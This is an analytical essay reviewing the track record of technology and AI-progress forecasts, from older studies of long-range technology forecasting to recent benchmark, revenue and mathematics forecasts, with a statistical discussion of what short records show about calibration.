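### Technology forecasts with known outcomes

Forecasts of new technology usually extend much further ahead and rarely come with a range or a probability. Luke Muehlhauser complains in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) that people who argue about the value of these forecasts tend to choose whichever old predictions suit them. He wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization that wanted to know how far it could trust forecasts of ten years or more. Studies that score every usable forecast in a set of documents are better evidence, because each famous miss or success counts only once.

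Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested nine features of forecasts and found that only method and horizon affected accuracy. Quantitative forecasts were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones. A forecast counted as successful if the event happened within 30% of the horizon on either side of the predicted date, so an event predicted in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, report that 38–39% of the forecasts with horizons up to ten years succeeded by this rule, compared with 14% of those with longer horizons.

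Open Philanthropy commissioned one of the co-authors to do a larger study of long-term forecasts only. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) examined 761 checkable forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, covering population, the economy, energy and the environment as well as technology. Her team could establish the outcome of 435 and left out 12 extreme cases, all failures, which slightly raises the reported success rate. The success rule was the same, except that when a forecast gave its own range of dates, the event had to happen within that range.

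| Method | Forecasts scored | Succeeded | Average miss, where the event has a date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending a measured trend | 78 | 49% | 5.4 years |
| Judging a trend without measurements | 36 | 42% | 7.3 years |
| Mathematical models | 107 | 38% | 5.0 years |
| Games and scenarios | 128 | 31% | 6.7 years |
| Asking experts | 58 | 17% | 10.1 years |
| Random guess | | 21% | |

Two other methods had only seven and eight forecasts each, too few to judge.

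Mullins concludes that every method beats a random guess, but the evidence of some skill is good only for scenarios, models and trends. Expert opinion did slightly worse than a random guess. The test checked whether any method was worse than guessing, and there wasn't enough evidence to say that one was. Blind guessing would produce a result as bad as the experts' about 30% of the time, so the data don't show whether the experts were better or worse than chance.

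The ranking of methods is also less certain than it appears, because there are only a few documents for each method. Nearly all the expert forecasts come from one report, published in 1964 by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Some of its wording was so vague that checkers thought they must have misread it. One forecast was that the military would use a light, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984, although soldiers had carried bazookas since 1942. Three documents extended measured trends, and their success rates were 68%, 43% and 20%. Success rates therefore varied as much between documents using the same method as between methods.

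Other research supports the general preference for trends. Mullins cites a 1983 study by Carbone and colleagues in which accuracy fell when experts revised quantitative forecasts. The study concerned ordinary data series, not models of an unprecedented technology, but it is a reason for some caution about the personal adjustments that the AI Futures Project's forecasters made to their models. Mullins also cites the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong, who found that groups who reach a judgement together do markedly worse than an average of separate judgements. The Good Judgment Project found the opposite with its online teams, which suggests that how a team shares information matters a great deal.

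#### Whether accuracy falls with the horizon

Unlike Fye and colleagues, Mullins found almost no effect of horizon. The success rate was 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 37% beyond that. The technology forecasts alone succeeded 37% of the time, so the population forecasts don't explain the difference from the earlier study's 14%. The choice of documents may explain it, because Open Philanthropy picked them partly for analytical rigour. The earlier study had also discarded horizons beyond 20 years as outliers.

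A steady success rate also means less than it seems to, because the allowed window grows with the horizon, from six years for a ten-year forecast to eighteen for a thirty-year forecast. If the success rate stays the same, the typical miss in years must grow roughly in proportion to the horizon, so someone who predicts an AI milestone 20 years ahead should expect to miss by about twice as many years as someone who predicts one ten years ahead.

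Both studies found that forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late. Mullins's finding is based only on the 236 events with a known date. The other 187 forecasts include some for events that have still not happened, and that will happen later than forecast if they happen at all. Leaving these out understates both the forecasters' optimism and the average misses in the table.

#### A much higher score for military technology

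Kott, the chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory, and Perconti, its director, got a far better result. They collected 81 forecasts from the 1990s about ground warfare in 2020, from sources as varied as a think-tank report and a novel. Ten senior Army scientists then rated the forecasts on a scale from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). The average rating was 0.76.

The difference comes mainly from the standard the scientists used. They counted a forecast as entirely true if any developed country had a tested system, a product on sale or an experimental unit in service by 2020, even if the technology had arrived twenty years early. For a 1996 forecast about 2020, the 30% rule would have accepted only arrivals from about 2013 to 2027. The scientists also made their judgments in 2018, two years before the deadline.

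Kott and Perconti had to rewrite many forecasts to make them checkable. When a writer had said that a technology might be available if research went well, Kott and Perconti changed this to a statement that it would be available. This makes it impossible to tell whether the writers were calibrated. A score of 0.76 would be excellent if the writers had been about 75% sure of each forecast, but it would show overconfidence if they had been 95% sure. Kott and Perconti also acknowledge that they did not count technologies that appeared but that nobody had predicted.

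Their most useful finding for AI is that accuracy varied by field. Forecasts about sensing, computing and communication averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. Albright found a similar gap in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002). A panel judged 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely in their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, and found fewer than half good and timely. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communications were correct, compared with fewer than half in all other fields. Albright's explanation is that computers were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, so forecasters had a trend to extend. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but they found no explanation in their data.

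This is encouraging for forecasts that extend a long, regular trend, such as the falling cost of computation. It is much weaker support for forecasts of what people will do with the technology or how much they will pay for it. In Mullins's study, economic forecasts did worst, with a success rate of 18%, compared with 37% for technology forecasts. Most of the economic forecasts came from scenarios and few from measured trends, which may partly explain their low success rate.

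### Who checks the forecasts

Kott and Perconti cite a count of at least 23 organizations worldwide whose main product for outside customers is technology forecasts. A customer who wanted to compare them would need all of each one's past forecasts and their outcomes. Muehlhauser looked for such records among long-range studies and found no sign that the people who wrote or funded the best-known ones had ever checked them against outcomes.

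One exception is TechCast, a long-running project that collects forecasts of the year technologies will reach 30% adoption in industrialized countries. William Halal reported in 2013 that its annual checks found an average error of about three years in one direction and one in the other for forecasts ten years ahead. That would be far better than the independent studies found. But Kott and Perconti could say only that the checks "apparently" relied on expert opinion about whether adoption had reached 30%. To verify the reported error, outsiders would need the full list of forecasts, including those for technologies that never reached that level.

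Mullins's documents give a small independent record for three research organizations. Battelle, a contract research organization, had seven successes out of seven forecasts in a 1983 report on agriculture. The Hudson Institute, a think tank, had 12 out of 32 for Kahn and Wiener's book, and RAND had 11 out of 61. These rates are weak evidence of the organizations' relative skill, because the subjects, dates and methods all differed. Muehlhauser points out that choosing easy questions can produce a high success rate, and that a comparison needs a baseline, such as the accuracy of a simple extrapolation made at the same time.

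He also notes that forecasters have little incentive to be accurate when nobody plans to check. The finance chiefs at least learned the stock market's return every year, and widened their ranges after a miss. A firm that publishes a figure for 2030 gets paid now, and will have replaced the forecast several times by 2030. Its customers may also include companies that sell into the market and would welcome a large number.

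### How much precision a market-size figure can bear

Market research firms usually publish a market's current size, its size in some later year and the annual growth rate that connects them. The arithmetic is compound interest:

future size = current size × (1 + growth rate)^years

Two firms can disagree about the future because they count different things today or because they expect different growth. Suppose, with invented figures, that two firms forecast "the AI market" in 2030:

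| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| What it counts | software and services | software, services, chips and servers |
| Size in 2026 | $250.0 billion | $500.0 billion |
| Annual growth | 30% | 20% |
| Size in 2030 | $714.0 billion | $1,036.8 billion |

Firm B expects slower growth than Firm A, but its total for 2030 is 45% higher, so a headline would make it look more optimistic. Its wider definition doubles the total, and its lower growth rate then reduces that by 27%. Readers can separate the two effects by comparing the firms' figures for a year that has already ended, because any gap in those figures comes from definitions or measurement rather than forecasts.

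Firm A's 2030 forecast of "$714.0 billion" is far more precise than its calculation allows. If the firm's growth rate is wrong by five percentage points in either direction, the forecast becomes $610 billion or $830 billion. To justify the final decimal, the firm would have to know average growth over four years to within about 0.002 percentage points and the market's current size to one part in 14,000. "About $700 billion" would be just as informative, and "$600 billion to $850 billion" would be more informative if the firm could say how often such ranges had been right.

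Changing definitions can also make the forecasts hard to check in 2030. Mullins's team had this problem with forecasts about the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia, which no longer existed, and about gross national product, which statisticians had largely replaced. "The AI market" is less stable than any of these. If an office program gains an AI assistant, one firm may count the program's whole price as AI revenue, another only the extra charge, and a third nothing. If Firm A began to include servers in 2028, its total might reach $714 billion in 2030 even though sales of the software and services it originally forecast had fallen well short.

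A single-figure forecast has no range whose coverage can be measured, so a reader has to build one from the firm's past errors. For each earlier forecast with the same horizon, the reader divides the outcome by the forecast, using the original definition for both. If the middle 80% of these ratios ran from 0.6 to 1.5, Firm A's $714 billion forecast would become a range of about $430 billion to $1.07 trillion. The method works only if the reader can find all of the firm's old forecasts, including those it has stopped mentioning.

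## How forecasts of AI progress have turned out

Market-size forecasts are hard to check because what they measure keeps changing. Forecasts of scores on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks for testing AI systems, are easier to check because developers publish their models' scores, and people can mostly agree a year later on what happened. Most forecasts of AI progress that have been checked against results are about benchmarks, and when they were wrong, AI had usually improved faster than the forecasters expected.

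### The first contests

Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, scored a contest that he had started in August 2021 on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. The forecasters gave probability distributions for the best score that any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The first deadline gave these results:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
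|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | problems from mathematics contests | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | multiple-choice exams, from high school to postgraduate level | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2 | recognizing actions in videos | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | recognizing images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

The results on MATH and MMLU were in the far upper tails of the forecasters' distributions. When the contest began, the best MATH score was 6.9%, and Steinhardt was surprised that the forecasters expected more than 50% by 2025. AI reached about that level in 2022, three years early.

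Hypermind's website limited how wide a distribution could be, which may have made some ranges too narrow. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought there was about a 40% chance that the limit alone had put the MMLU result outside his 90% range. The limit doesn't explain the miss on MATH. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record, to forecast the 2026 MATH score on a website without the limit. AI's 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of the group's 2026 distribution.

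The miss looked worse because of timing. The result for Minerva, the model that scored 50.3%, was published on 30 June 2022, the day the question closed. If it had been published a day later, the forecasters' error for that year would have been much smaller. But a commenter on the results pointed out that the forecasters could have looked at how fast scores rise after a new benchmark appears. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

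Some forecasters learned quickly from the miss. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the best MATH score by June 2023 was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of the forecast Steinhardt had registered a year earlier. The MMLU result was at his 66th percentile. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, did slightly better than him. The MATH result was within the range given by Hypermind's forecasters, but their range for MMLU was again far too low.

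### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, ran a larger exercise in 2022. It brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and AI, who answered 172 questions and tried to persuade each other. By 2025, 38 of the questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four results in AI:

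| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The figures for the three benchmarks most likely mean the chance of a score at least that high, because the participants stated percentiles of a distribution over scores, and the chance of any exact score would be close to zero. The olympiad figures are presumably the chance of a gold medal by 2025. Over many independent questions, a calibrated forecaster's figures of this kind would be spread evenly between 0% and 100%. All eight figures here are below 50%, but the four results are far from independent because better language models contributed to all of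 them.

In the first stage of the tournament, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be above 55%. Minerva was released at about the same time and scored 50.3%, and the superforecasters raised their forecasts in the final stage. By then the domain experts had a median forecast of 80%. According to Steinhardt, the experts' ranges were narrower than the superforecasters', so the experts did better because their ranges were centred higher, not because they were more cautious.

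The superforecasters also underestimated spending. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* reports their median forecast of $35 million for the cost of computation in the largest AI experiment of 2024. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the largest experiment of 2023 had already cost $60 million.

The Forecasting Research Institute found that, despite these errors, the superforecasters were about as accurate as the experts across all the resolved questions, and both groups easily beat a sample of the educated public. But the typical participant did no better than two simple rules, assuming nothing will change and extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than the typical participant,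 but it still did not beat extending the trend.

The forecasters made the opposite mistake about climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper in 2024 than it was, and they expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture far more than they did.

| Outcome in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Domain experts' median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
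| Cost of hydrogen from renewable electricity, per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology. This made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology, so their better results on AI may come as much from a general expectation of rapid progress as from knowledge of the field.

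### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The people who answered the AI Digest's survey around the start of 2025 were more enthusiastic about AI than the tournament's superforecasters. Epoch AI, which analyzed the survey, counted 421 respondents, most of whom followed the AI Digest on X or read its newsletter. Nearly three-quarters said they had some experience in AI, though usually five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

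Forecasters predicted results for the end of 2025, and some also gave 80% ranges. RE-Bench tests machine learning research tasks, and a score of 1 matches human experts. The next four benchmarks in the table test software repair, cybersecurity, computer use and very hard mathematics.

| Question | At time of forecast | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
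| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans who name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

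The respondents' ranges were much better calibrated than those of the finance chiefs, whose 80% ranges contained the stock market's return only 36% of the time. Across the five benchmarks, about 81% of the respondents' ranges contained the result, almost exactly the 80% expected. For revenue and public concern together, the share was about 65%. But only about a third of respondents gave valid ranges, and they may have been the most careful. All the ranges also concern the same seven outcomes. The OSWorld figure may be out of date, because Epoch AI later raised the result from 66.3% to 72.6%.

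#### Accurate medians and the errors behind them

The median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, partly because two errors cancelled out. In December 2024, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3 and reported that it had scored about 25% on the benchmark, where the previous best was 2%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result among people who answered before the announcement, and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards. The later respondents had started from a figure that was too high, because OpenAI had run the test itself, and when Epoch AI tested o3, its best score was closer to 18.7%.

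The respondents' forecast of 88% on SWE-bench Verified was too high. Some expected a high score because AI companies work hard to improve on this benchmark, and others because scores usually climb quickly through the middle of the scale and then level off near the top. Epoch AI considers these good arguments and has no firm explanation for the lower result. In its own tests of many models, 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model, so a single model would have had to solve slightly more problems than all of those models combined to reach 88%.

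The largest error in the benchmark forecasts was on Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 points too low. Judging from the few dozen respondents who gave reasons, some did not extend the existing trend, and others thought AI companies would be reluctant to publish high cybersecurity scores because these would draw attention to the danger.

Two of the benchmarks also had measurement problems. The RE-Bench result covers five of the seven tasks and one model, Gemini 3 Pro, so better models may have gone untested. Some respondents forecast RE-Bench scores above 1.82, the highest possible average across the seven tasks. OSWorld's developers rewrote most of its tasks in July 2025, so scores from before and after are hard to compare.

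Respondents who expected machines to outperform people at everything by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the others. The two groups were about equally accurate, with no statistically significant difference between their scores.

#### OpenAI's risk levels

The survey also asked about the risk levels that OpenAI assigns to its models. Respondents gave a median chance of 60% that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, 65% that the rating for acting autonomously would rise from low to medium, and 30% that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high. All three happened. The average Brier score of these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for forecasting 50% each time. OpenAI removed a fourth category, persuasion, so that question has no outcome.

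To get a high rating for weapons, a model had to either help an expert develop a new kind of threat or help someone with basic training create a known one. Many respondents argued that the first was unlikely, and Epoch AI believes they were right, but GPT-5.2 appears to have met the second condition. Forecasters can make this kind of mistake when they focus on a question's most dramatic condition even though an easier one is enough. Epoch AI also points to an earlier study in which superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated how much AI helps people in biology.

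### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute started a monthly survey of a fixed panel, known as LEAP. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from universities, industry and policy organizations, whose forecasts the institute compares with those of superforecasters and the public. Most of the questions have deadlines in 2030 or 2040, but AI has already passed some of the forecasts.

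The median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts gave a median forecast of 90% or more. The best score reached 94% by September 2026 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts and sits on the panel, was more optimistic than most panelists. He had expected 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but AI had already reached 40% by the end of 2025.

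Months before the LEAP panelists started, the AI Digest's respondents had forecast 40% for the end of 2025. The panelists had later information, but it did not make up for their expecting slower progress. They also underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of competitive programming problems. Todd's forecast of 23% for the end of 2026 was well above the panel's average, but the best score had already reached 53% by the end of 2025.

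Todd gives two main reasons for his low forecasts. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated steady progress on a logarithmic scale as a steady gain in percentage points. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size as a rise from 10% to 20%, not one from 10% to 12%.

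A score can't keep doubling as it nears 100%, but the odds of solving a problem can. The best FrontierMath score rose from 2% to 40.7% during 2025, which multiplied those odds by about 34. Nine more months at the same pace would give a score of about 91%, close to the 94% that AI reached. A forecaster could have made this calculation at the end of 2025, but would have had to assume that the pace of one unusually fast year would continue.

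#### Time horizons

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon. This is the length of software task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes with a given success rate. LEAP asked in April and May 2026 for the longest time horizon at 80% success that any model would have by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the medians:

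| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year when AI reaches an 80% time horizon of 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

The longest time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, three days before it closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already above the public's forecast for the end of the year and less than half an hour below the other two groups' forecasts. Todd forecast six hours, with a range of about five to nine, and wrote in October that this seemed on track. At six hours, the time horizon would have doubled twice since the survey opened, while the experts expected it to double a little more than once.

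The forecasts for an eight-hour time horizon haven't resolved yet. Reaching it from the May figure would take about 1.4 doublings, and the median expert expected this by 2030.

#### A forecast that started from the wrong number

Todd reports that most people on the panel expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, when the real figure was 5.7%. This is not clearly another underestimate of AI, because the panelists had been told that the figure was 2% in November 2024, based on an early version of an economics paper. A later version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues now use the midpoint, 4.1%. Most panelists had therefore expected the share to double from a starting point that was probably about half the true one.

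The range for 2024 contains both the panel's forecast for 2025 and the result. When researchers can't measure the present more precisely than that, a 1.7-point gap between forecast and result is weak evidence about the forecaster.

### Open problems in mathematics

The largest errors were in forecasts about new mathematics. In December 2024 AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics. Todd gives their median answer as about 2054. The survey's examples were the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions that the Clay Mathematics Institute listed in 2000 as the most important in the subject. Mathematicians had solved only one by 2025.

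In September 2026, AI appears to have solved the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, although Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. The researchers had expected a solution to take nearly 30 years, but if this one holds up, it came in less than two. The rule used to grade older technology forecasts allows an error of 30% of the horizon in either direction, so a forecast of 2054 would have counted as correct if the event had come between about 2045 and 2063.

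The median alone doesn't show how overconfident the researchers were, because someone with a median of 2054 might put the chance of a solution by 2027 at 10% or at 0.1%.

Todd gave AI a 7% chance of such a result by December 2027, an early forecast he calls "woefully off". If the Navier–Stokes solution stands, his forecast has a Brier score of 0.86. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and coming up with new ideas. By October 2026, AI had also solved hundreds of less famous open problems.

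LEAP's question was easier because it allowed until 2040 and counted AI that substantially helped people find a solution. The median expert gave a 60% chance, but Murphy and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts gave more than 81% and another quarter less than 30%. The same solution would give an 81% forecast a Brier score of 0.04 and a 30% forecast a score of 0.49. But even the optimists may not have expected the event in 2026, because a forecaster can give a high probability for 2040 and still have a median date in the 2030s.

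A few people came close. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who predicted rapid progress in mathematics in July 2025. Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, called the forecast "pure fantasy". One correct forecast is poor evidence of a person's skill, since many people make bold predictions and readers remember the ones that came true.

### Revenue

Forecasters have underestimated AI companies' revenue at least as consistently as they have underestimated benchmark scores. Companies usually report annualized revenue, which is the most recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve.

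| Forecaster | Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest respondents | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI 2027 | largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion | about $65 billion (Anthropic) |
| Todd | leading AI companies, end of 2026 | $225 billion | not yet known, possibly lower |

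The first of these errors came partly from an outdated starting figure and partly from underestimated growth. The survey told respondents that the three companies had annualized revenue of $4.7 billion, but this relied on a figure for OpenAI from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the survey's figure. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, so the outdated figure accounts for less than half of the miss. The rest arose because revenue grew about 4.8-fold rather than 3.4-fold.

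Some respondents may have thought the question was about total revenue for the year, which would be much lower than annualized revenue for a fast-growing company. Epoch AI checked the 33 written explanations and found that nine clearly referred to annualized revenue, two referred to the full year's total and 22 were unclear. The misunderstanding probably explains little of the error.

AI 2027 underestimated revenue growth, even though most people considered the scenario extreme and its other numbers were mostly too high. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised this to about 75%. Todd's forecast for the end of 2026 may turn out too high, although he says the likely result is within his range. If it does, it would show that a forecaster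 who has seen several underestimates can correct too far.

### Company leaders and headline predictions

Todd concludes that leaders of AI companies were the main group to overestimate AI progress, and only slightly. His rule of thumb is that events they predicted within six months took six to 18 months. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts also underestimated it, but by less.

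AI Forecast Ledger, a website that grades prominent predictions about AI, has a less flattering record. In August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions, and four were misses:

- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, on AI making radiologists obsolete
- Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, on AI writing 90% of code by 2025
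- Elon Musk, the head of xAI, on AI being smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on AI agents joining the workforce in 2025

The only hit was a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad by 2025.

The two assessments are compatible. The website logs the "loudest" predictions, which are likely to be the boldest, and counts a prediction as a miss whether it comes true a month late or never. Todd's rule measures how late predictions come true, so a prediction of "within six months" that comes true after 12 fits his rule but counts as a miss on the website. The delay is more useful to someone planning for the next few years, but Todd's rule is also easier to satisfy, because a range of six to 18 months is wide compared with the original six.

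Whether leaders were only slightly too optimistic also depends on which of their forecasts one counts. Murphy and colleagues describe leaders of the top AI companies as predicting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. Most of that period is still to come, so these forecasts can't be scored yet. Todd's assessment covers only 18 months and relies on his own judgement of what the leaders meant. He also graded his own forecasts and found that three results fell inside his ranges and two fell far above them.

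### Technical and social forecasts

At least one social forecast was too high rather than too low. The AI Digest's respondents expected the share of Americans who call computers or advancing technology the country's most important problem to rise to about five times its starting level, but it rose by only about half. Some had expected job losses and worries about AI safety to push the share above 5%. Epoch AI suspects that many people picked a round number, such as 1% or 2%, without much thought. It also compares the result to the common complaint that technologists tend to overestimate how much other people care about their technology.

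Three AI Futures Project staff members known for predicting rapid progress placed 10th, 16th and 41st among 413 ranked respondents, according to the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. They did particularly well on the questions about public concern and Cybench. Their weakest forecasts were on SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, where they expected faster progress than happened.

Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that forecasts about AI technology have held up better than those about politics and culture. His main example is Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like*, written in 2021. Kokotajlo correctly expected chatbots to develop into systems that write notes to themselves and then into agents that carry out tasks. He also expected the largest training run of 2024 to use about 5×10²⁵ arithmetic operations, which Nardo counts as correct. But he expected a surge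 of AI propaganda and an internet split into separate ideological worlds, and has since said he was probably wrong about AI changing people's political views. *AI 2027*, which he co-wrote, has China bringing its AI companies and computing power under central control by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete independently.

The explanation is plausible because a forecaster can extend a regular trend in computing power or benchmark scores but has no comparable data series for how a government will respond to a new technology. Epoch AI also thinks its respondents did worse on real-world effects partly because they had less good data to extend.

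But Nardo's examples come from a small group of people who were unusually optimistic about AI's capabilities. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament also made technical forecasts, and on average they gave what happened a probability of less than 10%. The researchers in the AI Impacts survey appear to have missed by decades on mathematics, though they knew the technology well. Good technical forecasts have come mainly from people who extended fast trends and believed the result.

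Some social and economic forecasts have also been right. Todd wrote in early 2025 that most of the economy would probably carry on as normal for a while, and he and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. He reports that there have been none. This was easier to forecast than political change, because forecasters only had to assume that large economies change slowly. In the 2022 tournament, a rule that assumed no change matched or beat the typical forecaster.

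## What a short record can prove about calibration

Todd found low forecasts in almost every group, but a run of low forecasts alone doesn't show that the forecasters are badly calibrated or that everyone should move their dates for future milestones earlier. A calibrated forecaster sometimes misses several times in a row, and how often that happens depends on the number of questions and on whether the answers have a common cause.

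### How many resolved questions it takes

A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives 80% ranges for five unrelated quantities will capture all five outcomes 33% of the time (0.8⁵) and exactly four 41% of the time. The forecaster will capture three or fewer the remaining 26% of the time, so a score of three out of five is weak evidence about calibration.

Of the five results Todd forecast, three fell inside his ranges and two fell far above them. If these were 80% ranges, two misses in five is unremarkable, but their direction is a little more informative. Each outcome has a 10% chance of landing above a calibrated 80% range, and two or more of five would do so only about 8% of the time. This is weak evidence that his forecasts were biased towards slow progress.

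A longer record can separate calibrated forecasters from overprecise ones. One way to test for overprecision is to count misses and flag the forecaster if the count reaches a threshold that a calibrated forecaster would reach at most 5% of the time. The table shows how many independent questions this test needs to catch an overprecise forecaster 80% of the time.

| True coverage of the forecaster's 80% ranges | Independent questions needed |
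|---|---|
| 70% | about 115 |
| 60% | 35 (alarm at 12 misses) |
| 36%, as for the finance chiefs | 9 (alarm at 5 misses) |

Very few AI forecasters have 35 resolved ranges. The finance chiefs' overprecision was easy to detect because it was so large. Their 13,346 forecasts were weaker evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would have been, because they covered less than ten years of stock market returns and so only about ten separate one-year outcomes.

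### Results with a common cause

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3% to four AI results that later happened. If the results were independent, multiplying these probabilities gives a chance of about 3 in 100,000 that all four would happen.

This figure exaggerates the surprise even if the results were independent, because multiplying several probabilities gives a small number even when nothing surprising has happened. Any sequence of four coin tosses, for example, has a probability of only 1 in 16. The statistician Ronald Fisher's method corrects for this by calculating how often a calibrated forecaster's four numbers would have a product at least as small. That would happen about 0.8% of the time for the superforecasters and about 13% for the domain experts, whose four figures were higher. If the four results were independent, they are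 fairly strong evidence against the superforecasters' calibration. They are weak evidence against the experts' calibration whether or not they were independent.

But better language models contributed to all four results. Suppose a superforecaster thought there was a 10% chance of a much faster trend, and that under this trend the four results had chances of 80%, 60%, 90% and 20%. If she gave them small chances under the slower trend, her overall forecasts could exactly match the four numbers above. The chance of all four happening would then be about 0.9%, roughly 280 times what it would be if the results were independent. In the extreme case, where a single trend determines all four results, the chance of all four is that of the least likely one, 2.3%. The superforecasters' four low forecasts would then reflect a single bad or unlucky judgement.

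Statisticians express this as an effective number of observations. If *n* questions have an average correlation of ρ between their misses, they carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Four benchmarks with a correlation of 0.7 provide about as much information as 1.3 independent questions. The tournament's 38 resolved questions would be equivalent to about eight independent questions if the correlation were only 0.1. The effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, so at that correlation it would stay below ten however many questions were added. Adding a fifth or sixth benchmark for the same year helps very little, and adding forecasters doesn't help at all, since 421 people forecasting the same seven outcomes still provide only seven outcomes. Questions from other years and other fields are more useful. The tournament's climate questions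 help, for example, because forecasters expected too much progress on them.

### Which questions people asked

The choice of questions can also make a group look biased. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the AI Digest survey helps track something like the "AI 2027 worldview", in which automated AI research leads to a surge in capabilities. Such a survey naturally covers the quantities that would rise fastest if that view were right. A survey about robots in homes or hospitals might have given a different impression of whether forecasters underestimate progress.

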